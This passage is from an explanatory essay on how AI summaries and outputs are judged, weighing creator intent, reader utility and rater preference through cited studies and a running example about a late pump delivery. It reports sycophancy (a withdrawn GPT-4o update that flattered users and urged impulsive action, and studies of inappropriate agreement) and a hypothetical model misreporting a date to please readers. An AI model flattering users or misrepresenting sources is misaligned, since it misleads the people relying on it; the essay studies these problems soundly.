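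Simplification also left out information. Ash and colleagues report that a simple summary of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, didn't mention the evidence of psychological harm. A reader could correctly answer a question about which way the Court ruled without learning one of the decision's best-known arguments.

### What readability formulas measure

GPT-4's court summaries did much better than Justia's on the Flesch reading ease formula, in which a higher score means an easier text:

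reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The score depends only on the length of sentences and words. If a model swapped the old and new delivery dates in summary B, the score would not change, but Tom would tell his customer the wrong day.

For *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 short summaries, mostly one sentence long, that researchers had written in annotated bibliographies to describe the papers they cited. Five open-weight models then summarized the same papers' abstracts. On the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates the years of American schooling a text requires, the researchers' summaries averaged 15.3 and the abstracts 16.2. The models' averages ranged from 18.1 to 23.8, so by this measure their summaries were harder to read than the abstracts.

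Sentence length explains part of the gap. The researchers averaged 22 words per sentence and the models between 25 and 38, although the prompt included the length of the human summary. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models also used more jargon, while the researchers wrote for readers from other fields. This is plausible, but nobody tested what readers understood, and a geneticist may well read a technical term faster than a paraphrase. In Guo's experiment, the model's summaries got better readability scores but readers understood the human summaries better, so a gap in these scores is weak evidence in either direction.

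### People who use the output

Comprehension tests check whether readers understand an output, but people usually want it for some further purpose. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for studying people as they work with a model, in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They used four models of the time, including three versions of GPT-3.

In one task, crowdworkers corrected language models' summaries of BBC articles. They edited summaries from a model called TextDavinci the least, changing about 12 words in each, and rated that model the most helpful. They changed about 16 words per summary from TextBabbage, a smaller model. But outside evaluators, who only read the summaries, judged 89% of TextBabbage's to be consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's, and also rated TextBabbage's the most relevant.

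TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles. Raters had also rewarded copying in OpenAI's 2019 Reddit experiment, but here copying gave the editors more work. The number of changes is a useful measure because it records what people did with a summary. However, these editors were paid to follow instructions and didn't need the finished summaries.

In another task, 350 people solved crosswords with a model's help. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, but its users got significantly more letters right on only one, and did significantly worse on a *New York Times* puzzle. TextBabbage's users got 47% of letters right, the lowest for any model, yet they rated it slightly more helpful than the two models whose users got 55% and 56%. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent but false answers misled people. For example, TextBabbage named the United States as the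 winner of the 2018 World Cup.

Crossword players want to enjoy the puzzle as well as get the answers right. One player remarked that it might be less fun if the AI gave all the answers. A designer should therefore measure enjoyment for crosswords, as for fiction. But the players rated helpfulness separately from enjoyment, and their helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to how well they did.

These models are long out of date, but *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with newer ones. In its experiment, 126 people solved maths and trivia questions by following step-by-step plans from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Before each question, they saw two plans and chose the one they thought would help more. They then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice.

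Some people are better at maths than others, so a bad plan can look good if skilled people happen to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = σ( γ · (θ − β) )

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. If γ is 1, a person with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly with a plan that makes the difficulty 0, and a 50% chance with a plan that makes it 1. The plan with the lower difficulty is more helpful. The full method also considers how long people took to answer correctly.

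The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one only 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4o chose the more helpful plan 59% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia. Six reward models picked it between 51% and 60% of the time, and they were mostly better at predicting which plan people preferred.

These figures probably understate how well people choose. Plans averaged only about seven attempts each, so the researchers' estimate of which plan helped more was noisy, and even a perfect judge would sometimes have disagreed with it. In a second comparison, which doesn't rely on those estimates, people were generally about as fast and accurate with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen.

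Some flaws in the plans were hard to see before anyone used them. One trivia question asked which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, comes from. People preferred a plan that used a single search, but when somebody tried it, it led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the question into two searches, and everybody who used it got the answer. In a sample of 100 failures, most came from carrying out a correct step badly, so checking the plans for errors wouldn't have prevented them.

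A plan is more likely than a summary to fail in a way that nobody can foresee by reading it. Tom can see at once that summary B contains the date he needs. The result is therefore most relevant to instructions, advice and code, where the reader has to do something that may go wrong.

### Different readers and different times

One objection to reader utility is that different readers need different things. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with about 200 people, who read summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest summaries. People who knew more reported similar experiences at all three levels, but they skipped more of the simplest summaries. They most often skipped the section on the study's limitations.

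If a designer averaged these readers' results, the simplest summary might score highest, and its drawbacks for knowledgeable readers wouldn't show up in how engaging they said it was. The natural solution is to measure each group's results separately and give the groups different versions. August and colleagues recommend the plainest language only for audiences who know very little about the topic.

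The groups have to differ in something that affects the result, and designers may not know in advance what that is. In Chan's experiment, none of education, health literacy, age, sex or familiarity with the topic significantly predicted who gained from a personal summary, though 50 people is too few to rule out moderate effects.

Measuring by group is also expensive. For a share p of correct answers and a difference d between two versions, a common rule of thumb for the number of independent answers needed per version is

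n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

A researcher would need around 2,600 answers for each version to detect the overall gain in Google's experiment, which was 3.9 points at an accuracy of about 46%. Detecting the same gain in each of six groups of readers would take about 31,000 answers in total. Detecting a gain of 14.6 points would take only about 190 answers per version, so it's practical to look for large differences between groups but not small ones.

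Another objection is that some benefits appear late. Suppose Tom reads B and the call goes well, but in September Mara resigns because nobody has relieved her of the second job. Replacing her costs the firm far more than two weeks without pumps would have. B was the most useful summary over ten minutes, but A might have been the most useful over six months. None of the comprehension tests above could detect a difference like this, because readers answered soon after reading.

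Designers can follow a small share of readers for longer and check whether the quick measure predicts the later result. If people who answer more questions correctly also make better decisions months later, the questions are a reasonable substitute. Balepur and colleagues suggest collecting evidence of real results for selected cases and using judgments that are easier to collect for the rest. Random assignment still works over six months, but so many other things influence what Tom does in that time that the study would need many more readers.

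A longer horizon also makes it easier for designers to impose their own idea of what is good for the reader. Tom asked for one sentence before a phone call, not for advice on keeping his staff. Balepur and colleagues warn that a model optimized only for helpfulness could become paternalistic. Designers can limit this by asking readers what they are trying to achieve and measuring whether the output helps them achieve it, even when readers are poor judges of which output will help.

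### Helping the reader by changing the meaning

The most serious objection is that judging a summary by its results can reward the model for misreporting Mara's date. Suppose the model tells Tom that the pumps will arrive on 20 June instead of 15 June. Tom promises the customer 20 June, the pumps arrive on 15 June, and the customer is delighted. If the designer measures only how happy Tom's customers are, this summary scores higher than the accurate one, and training will teach the model to add five days to delivery dates.

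Asking Tom what Mara wrote would expose the change, because he would answer wrongly. That is a reason to include understanding in the definition of reader utility, alongside task success. It only partly answers the objection, since a designer could decide that a happy customer matters more than a correct answer. A duty not to misrepresent Mara therefore needs a justification other than Tom's results.

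Simplifying a text can unintentionally change its meaning. *FactPICO* (2024) compared plain-language summaries of medical studies by three models and found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote less factual summaries than Alpaca, an otherwise weaker model, and added more false information. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but Chan's results suggest that adding explanations for a particular reader still carries some risk.

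Sometimes it's debatable whether the meaning has changed. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), readers from other sciences compared summaries of computer science papers with GPT-4o-mini's simplified versions. They judged the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, though nobody tested their comprehension. Computer scientists then edited some of the summaries, with instructions to keep necessary technical terms and the strength of the original claims. In one, the model had changed "computational lexicon" to "computer-based dictionary", and the editor changed it back. The paraphrase is fine for a biologist who wants the gist, but one who wants to find related papers needs the original term.

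A summarizer has less freedom to change the strength of a claim. If researchers wrote that a drug may reduce pain, a summary that drops "may" is easier to read but misrepresents them. A patient who takes the drug because of that summary might benefit, but would still be mistaken about what the researchers said.

Designers can check fidelity separately from utility, but the check shouldn't treat every addition as an error. In Guo's experiment, readers who thought a summary had added useful background tended to answer more questions correctly. A definition of emphysema helps a patient even if the original paper, written for lung specialists, doesn't contain one. The check has to distinguish true explanations from invented findings, and the summary can label explanations as additions so that readers don't attribute them to the researchers.

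## Having the creator or the user do the rating

Designers could ask the person who wrote a source whether a summary changed its meaning, and the person who made a request whether the output met it. Mara could tell them whether a summary conveyed her hint, and Tom could tell them whether it gave him the date he needed. But both may also prefer an output for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as Mara's wish to look good or Tom's wish to hear that he is right.

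### Journalists as judges of AI news answers

Public broadcasters have tried this on a large scale. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organized 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Then 271 of the broadcasters' journalists judged the answers, including 2,709 to the shared questions, without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

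The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), such as a cited article that didn't support the claim, followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Of the answers that cited the broadcaster's own work, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy, and 6% added opinions that a reader could take for the broadcaster's.

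Some of these errors would be obvious to anyone who opened the source. An article cited for the Belgian broadcaster VRT's question reported that climate change had intensified 25 of the 29 weather disasters that scientists had enough information to study. ChatGPT gave the figure as 25 of 219. Other errors were easier to spot for someone who knew the source. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as if it were news. An outsider might have suspected from the lewd joke in the quotation that the segment was comedy, but a Radio France journalist would know. This error about the kind of text is a failure of categorial intent.

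The journalists worked for the organizations that published the sources but had not necessarily written them. They judged whether the published text supported an answer, so the study provides little evidence about what only a reporter would know.

Their employers also had an interest in the result, because the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, and errors strengthen that case. To keep the judgments fair, project teams at each broadcaster checked the evidence for every significant problem, and a central team checked it again. But no disinterested raters judged the same answers, so it's unclear whether the journalists were unusually strict. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, which could reflect differences in the answers, in strictness, or both. The rates are also out of date.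 The BBC's rate had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its earlier study and this one.

A few of the complaints were about wording. ChatGPT wrote that the Belgian broadcaster RTBF considered Donald Trump's methods for setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed", and the evaluator objected that RTBF had used neither word. That objection is fair, because readers would have thought the criticism was RTBF's own. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to the phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because it considered "positive" a value judgment. This objection is more debatable, because a summarizer could only copy if creators treated every new word as a distortion.

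### Authors and their own papers

Scientists' summaries of their own papers give some idea of what creators might reward. Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *TLDR*, built a dataset called SciTLDR, which contains two kinds of one-sentence summary. Authors wrote the first kind when they submitted papers to OpenReview, a site for peer review. For the second kind, computer science students read the first 128 words of a reviewer's comment and rewrote the reviewer's description of the paper. Two researchers then recorded the kinds of information in both summaries of 76 papers:

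| Kind of information | Authors' summaries | Summaries based on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the method | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| Results or findings | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| Value, such as "novel" or "state-of-the-art" | 23.7% | 7.9% |

Authors were three times as likely to mention how good or new the work was. They also stayed closer to the paper's wording. In their summaries, 9.6% of the words were absent from the paper, compared with 20.2% for the summaries based on reviews.

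Vanity may not explain the difference. Reviews often open with a neutral description, and the students were told to leave out criticism. The figures also measure how authors write, and people may prefer something different when they judge, as one of the freelancers in the news summarization study seemed to. But if authors judge as they write, a model trained on their choices would learn to advertise papers in the authors' own phrases.

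Cachola and colleagues also used authors as judges but asked them a narrower question. They emailed authors two summaries of their paper, each written by a different model, and asked them to score each one from 1 (false or misleading) to 3 (mostly correct), ignoring anything the summary left out. Twenty-nine authors replied, covering 64 papers. Both models averaged 2.5, and they tied on 42 papers.

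This is a good question to ask a creator because it is about whether a summary is true, not whether the creator likes it. The authors could also answer it without the careful reading that an outsider would need. But nobody else scored the same summaries for correctness, so the exercise doesn't show whether authors are more accurate than outsiders.

Designers could test whether creators are attached to their wording by showing them paraphrases with the same content. If Mara accepts "the pumps will arrive on 15 June, not 1 June" but rejects "the pumps will be two weeks late", she objects to the phrasing. The designers could also ask her to write down her main point before she sees any summaries, so that an appealing summary can't change her account of what she meant.

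### Searchers' labels at Bing

Requesters are easier to recruit than creators, because they are already using the product. Search companies have long needed to know whether a page is relevant to a search, and usually pay third parties to judge. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's Bing uses judgments from the searchers themselves.

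Third-party raters can be consistently wrong. Someone who searches for a company's name may want its home page, but a contractor who doesn't realize this may rate an informative article about the company higher. Thomas and colleagues point out that more labels from the same contractors won't correct the error.

Bing collects labels from searchers at or close to the time of their search, while they can see the whole results page. They describe what they were looking for and mark at least two results as good, neutral or bad. Many are Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal searches, and some are members of the public. By the time of the study, this had produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other.

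That is still too few to cover everything Bing wants to measure, so the researchers had GPT-4 label other results. They tried different prompts and kept the one whose judgments best matched the searchers' labels. Bing's best crowdworkers predicted searchers' preferences 19% more accurately than its typical crowdworkers did, employees 24% more accurately, and GPT-4 28% more accurately. GPT-4 also cost a twentieth as much as the typical crowdworkers.

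A model can thus be a better third-party judge than people are, if designers have first-party labels for choosing the prompt. A second experiment shows why they need the labels. The researchers compared GPT-4's judgments of 3,000 documents with those of the assessors who had written the search topics. Across 32 prompts, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking GPT-4 to score a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to simulate five judges lowered it by 0.13. When the researchers reworded the best prompt, kappa varied between 0.50 and 0.72, and nobody could have told which version would do best by reading them.

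A prompt picked as the best of many can seem better than it is. To check for this, the researchers randomly split the 3,000 documents in half 1,000 times. The prompt that did best on one half always beat the basic prompt on the other half. They don't report a similar check for the Bing figures, which come from private experiments.

Searchers are also in a good position to judge their results. Someone looking for a company's home page knows when they have found it, whereas people can be poor at predicting which plan will help them solve a problem.

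### Guessing which users paid attention

Chatbot users judge outputs too. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to choose. The user knows what they meant by the question, but nobody pays them to think about the choice, and some will click either answer to dismiss the request. A company can't easily check users' choices with test questions, because users write the questions.

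Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one of them generally better. An attentive user should pick the better model's answer more often than a careless one would. Their formula is

P(user picks the better model's answer) = ½ + η · (p − ½)

Here p is the probability that a fully attentive user would pick that answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Suppose p is 0.74 and each user makes 50 choices. An attentive user (η = 1) will pick the better model about 37 times, one with an η of 0.5 about 31 times, and someone who clicks at random about 25 times. The method then works as follows:

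1. Start with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users.
2. For each user, calculate which levels of attentiveness best fit both the guess and the user's choices.
3. Revise the guess to match these results, and repeat until it stops changing.
4. Discard the choices of the users who seem least attentive, and train on the rest.

In tests with 400 simulated users, discarding the bottom 20% raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then pick each model equally often.

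A user's choices alone can't separate how attentive the user is from p, the chance that an attentive user picks the better model. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a p of 0.6, or mostly careless with a p of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating p by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples, which would mean that third parties help decide which users' ratings count.

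The method can discard careful choices by users with unusual needs. Suppose the better model writes long answers, and Tom, who is usually in a hurry, carefully picks whichever answer is shorter. If the shorter answer comes from the better model only half the time, the method will assign Tom an η of 0 and discard his choices. The main experiments assume that the better model wins equally often with every attentive user, and the researchers suggest sorting users into groups when this isn't true. Their simulated users couldn't reveal the problem, because a reward model made all the attentive choices and the careless ones were random. Unless users are grouped well, the filter could remove the personal knowledge that was the reason for asking them.

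### Learning from corrections

An edit shows which output someone preferred, as a click does, but also what they wanted changed in the other one. If Tom deletes everything in summary C except the new delivery date, designers get a comparison in which his version is preferred to the model's draft. They also learn which words he didn't want, though not whether he thought them false or just unnecessary.

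Companies that translate a lot of text have large archives of such corrections. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) used one such archive to teach a model a company's vocabulary. The company's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", including "Übertragung" for data and "Übergabe" for goods. The researchers found 123,518 machine translations in which a professional translator had replaced one of the dictionary's terms with another.

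They first trained a model to imitate the corrected translations, which raised the share of terms it got right from 36.1% to 53.7%. They then continued training it with the corrected translation as the preferred output and the machine's draft as the rejected one. This part of the loss was

loss = distance between [log π(edit) − log π(draft)] and a fixed margin

where each log π is an average over the tokens. Training therefore makes the edit more probable relative to the draft until the gap reaches the margin, and the researchers added a version that counts only the tokens in the disputed terms. The best combination of these losses with further imitation got 56.3% of terms right. But further imitation of just the corrected terms, with no rejected drafts, reached 56.1%. So the corrections were valuable, but most of the benefit came from imitating them, and rejecting the drafts added little.

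The corrections also contained information that the dictionary didn't. GPT-4.1 got 43.5% of terms right without the dictionary and only 37.1% with it, because the dictionary lists all the permitted translations but not which one the company wants in a given sentence.

The translators in this study neither wrote the source text nor needed the translation, so their edits are expert third-party judgments. Berger and colleagues note that different translators chose different terms. The same training would work with edits by the creator or the reader, who would correct the text to fit what they meant or needed.

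Corrections also go out of date. A translator who fixes a weak draft keeps much of its structure, so the corrected version may be worse than what a newer model would write unaided. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) found this with Amazon's English-to-Hindi translations. They trained a recent model on corrections to older systems' drafts and measured how many translations passed seven automatic quality checks. Direct preference optimization barely changed the pass rate (−0.4 percentage points).

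Their own method lowers the probability of both the old draft and its correction, but lowers the draft's more. It also penalizes the model for becoming less likely to produce its original translation, and limits how far the model's predictions can move at each token. The model thus learns from the difference between draft and correction without imitating either. The pass rate rose by 14.9 points on the automatic checks and by 13.8 points on checks by professional translators.

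Nearly all the improvement was in style and fluency. The share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points when rated by the automatic judge and by 3.5 when rated by the translators. The researchers had selected corrections that mainly made the Hindi more conversational, as the company's style guide required, and the model apparently learned to do this but preserved meaning less well. In English-to-Turkish, where they used all the corrections, accuracy rose by 1 point and the overall pass rate by 4.6.

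### Rewarding agreement

The main danger in learning from users is that people like being agreed with. Suppose Tom tells his assistant that the customer has no right to be annoyed about the pumps. One answer agrees, and another points out that the firm had promised the pumps for 1 June. If Tom gives the first a thumbs-up, he is reporting his reaction accurately, but a model trained on it will learn to flatter him, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

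In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

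OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A few third parties had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the requesters' ratings, which had probably helped to cause it.

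OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret an answer, but someone whose mistaken belief is never tested could stay satisfied for years.

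In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace where sycophancy comes from. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. An AI judge scored responses from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation) and assessed whether the user's claim was valid. In one check, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

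The researchers first examined three datasets of human choices. The table shows how often the preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative:

| Dataset | Who chose | More | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 data | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
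| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People therefore preferred agreeable responses only slightly, and often when the user was right. This is evidence against the theory that raters generally choose flattery.

A slight preference can still have a large effect if training exploits it. Excluding ties, people in the first dataset chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time. A reward model that had learned only this tendency would score that response about 0.35 higher. With the β of 0.05 that OpenAI used for its Reddit summaries, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the agreeable response by exp(0.35/0.05), or more than 1,000. For Community Alignment, the same calculation gives a factor of about 7. Real reward models learn many other things, and real training stops well short of the ideal, so these figures show only how the tendency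 could grow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets to test this.

The datasets differed most when users were wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users of the site, so this may mean that people reward agreement most when they are wrong about their own lives. The evidence is weak, because the datasets also contain different questions and responses. The researchers think the instructions matter too, since people choosing a favourite chatbot may judge differently from people asked to consider values.

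Removing users doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The researchers chose 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had Claude Opus write scoring rules for an AI judge based on them. For "social harmony", the rules rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with rules that emphasized each value, and again with rules that emphasized its opposite. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rules emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. The rate was higher with the value than with its opposite for all 20 values, but when the researchers tried 20 values chosen at random, it was higher for some and lower for others.

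Telling a model about its user had the largest effect. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement, each written for a fictional person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. When a long conversation about maths and science separated the profile from the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points.

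This is a problem for anyone who wants to serve requesters better, because a model needs to know about Tom to give him what he needs. But personal information doesn't always make models more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with invented profiles. When people asked for personal advice, the profiles made models more emotionally supportive but also more willing to challenge how the person had described the problem. In debates, the profiles made models more open to the user's position. An AI judge made these assessments too, and neither study used real people's profiles. A designer would have to test a personalized assistant in the role it will play.

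### The laboratories' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and neither treats pleasing the user as sufficient. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update notes that the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. The company had this rule when it released the sycophantic model, and acknowledged afterwards that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which also covers conflicting instructions and honesty.

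Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. It asks Claude, when helping users, to balance their immediate requests with their wellbeing. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes a passage that asks Claude to look beyond what users want now to their "long-term flourishing". Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses. A response that a user would like more can therefore rank lower if it serves the user worse.

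An assistant could serve both Tom's immediate and longer-term interests by giving him summary B straight away and reminding him of Mara's workload after the call. If Tom gave the reminder a thumbs-down, he might mean that it was irrelevant or that he didn't want to think about it. A designer could find out which by asking him, or by checking later whether he had talked to Mara.

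## Choosing among the standards and combining them

Many outputs have no room for a compromise like the reminder after Tom's call, so designers have to decide which standard comes first.

### The best case for each standard

The best argument for putting creator intent first is that readers rely on it. Tom can use a summary of Mara's email only if it tells him what she wrote. Creators also seldom see what a model does with their text, so they can't complain about it as a dissatisfied reader can. But suppose a manufacturer announces that the buckle on a child's car seat can open in a crash, and words the notice to discourage parents from returning the seat. A summary that serves this purpose puts children in danger. Designers could put the notice's meaning first and ignore its purpose, but several accurate summaries will usually convey that meaning, so they would need another standard to choose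 between them.

The case for reader utility is simpler. People summarize and translate texts because somebody needs the result, so a summary that helps nobody has failed, whatever the original author or a rater thinks of it. But suppose a doctor writes that smoking has raised a patient's risk of a stroke by half. A summary that calls a stroke "almost certain" might persuade the patient to quit, which would leave the patient better off, but it would also attribute a false claim to the doctor.

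Raters are useful partly because designers can ask them tens of thousands of questions before anyone relies on the model. They also have less at stake. Mara wants to look good, and users sometimes reward flattery, but a contract rater gains nothing from either. But raters may lack context. Suppose a negotiator sends a partner a long account of a new deal that ends "Treat this one like Lisbon." Raters who don't know what happened in Lisbon would probably prefer a summary that omits this line, although it is the only instruction in the message.

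### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with:

| Target | What the system does | One of Gabriel's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may be too literal, as when King Midas got his wish |
| Expressed intentions | What the person intends it to do | The person may intend something foolish or harmful |
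| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them, or have learned to expect too little |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt somebody |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in somebody's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

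Gabriel mostly discusses one person with one AI system, so "the person" here is Tom. Creator intent is therefore missing from the list, as it is from Christiano's definition of alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the list and asks whether developers should consider only the user.

Reader utility is closest to informed preferences and interests. If Tom had known how the call would go, he would have wanted the summary that helped him most. But utility is narrower than interests, because it concerns the effects of one summary, not whether Tom's life goes well.

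Rater preference resembles revealed preference in that designers infer it from choices, but raters don't have to live with the results and are answering a question the designers wrote. Gabriel doubts that people's revealed preferences have much authority even over what an AI system does for them. A rater's preferences would have still less authority over what it does for a user like Tom.

Gabriel favours values because a principle can combine several targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless they harm others. The rule "Give Tom what he asks for, unless it misreports Mara" has the same structure. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put into practice. According to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), research still often moves between values,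 preferences and stakeholders' requirements without explaining the choice.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel (2025) argues that designers should get their principles from fair processes and be able to justify them to the people affected. Those people would include Mara as well as Tom.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to people, not designers' ultimate target. They propose that an AI system should meet the norms suited to its social role. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and respects other people's values. They think that much existing training already works this way, because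 a contractor who marks one reply as more truthful is applying a norm, not reporting a personal preference.

Role norms settle some disputes between creators and readers. For example, a good interpreter doesn't change a delivery date, even if both sides would be happier. But the norms don't settle the dispute over Mara's email, because Mara and Tom would disagree about the model's role. A good assistant to Tom would give him B, the new date, while a good messenger for Mara would give him A, which mentions her two jobs, and a good minute-taker would write C, which covers most of the email. Once somebody has chosen the role, its norms rule out many responses.

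Norms can also conflict within a single role, because a good assistant to Tom should also respect Mara. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is "far less obvious" what it means to assist several people with conflicting values. People face similar conflicts between their own roles. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a supervisor whose student urgently needs time on the day a funder expects a deliverable.

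Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people concerned should negotiate the norms, or that designers should work out what those people would agree to. People can still dispute which norms to choose, but agreement is easier. Mara and Tom may never agree about this email, because each already knows which summary they want. But both write some emails and read others, so they would probably agree that a summary must not misreport the writer and that the reader can choose its length. They might still disagree about whether the summary should point out a hint.

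Agreement is harder when people don't switch between the roles of creator and reader. A broadcaster whose articles appear in AI news answers is nearly always the creator, so it has little reason to accept a rule that favours readers, and the stronger side may get its way. Agreeing on norms also doesn't guarantee agreement about cases. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that stakeholders can discuss the same norms and observations and still disagree.

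### Three rules and three winners

If designers want more than one standard to count, they need a rule for combining them. Suppose the three summaries of Mara's email have these scores out of 10:

| Summary | Creator intent | Reader utility | Rater preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Mara's two jobs and the late order | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| B: the new delivery date | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| C: most of the email | 7 | 7 | 9 |

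Replacing any of these summaries with another lowers at least one score. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes a training method designed to reach points like these, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. A problem can have many such points, so designers still have to choose one.

A weighted sum is, according to *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), the typical way to combine objectives when training language models:

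total = w₁ · intent + w₂ · utility + w₃ · rater preference

The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, A gets 5.3, B gets 6.7 and C gets 7.7, so C wins.

With a strict order of priority, designers compare the summaries on the most important standard and use the next one only to break ties. If creator intent comes first, they choose summary A, and they would choose it even if it were useless to Tom.

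The third rule is to maximize utility subject to a minimum of fidelity to the creator:

choose the summary with the highest utility among those with intent ≥ m

If m is 5, all three summaries qualify and B wins. Engineers use the same three rules for other problems. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) describes all three rules and shows that a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order of priority if the weights are far enough apart. For whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights in the ratio 121 to 11 to 1 are enough.

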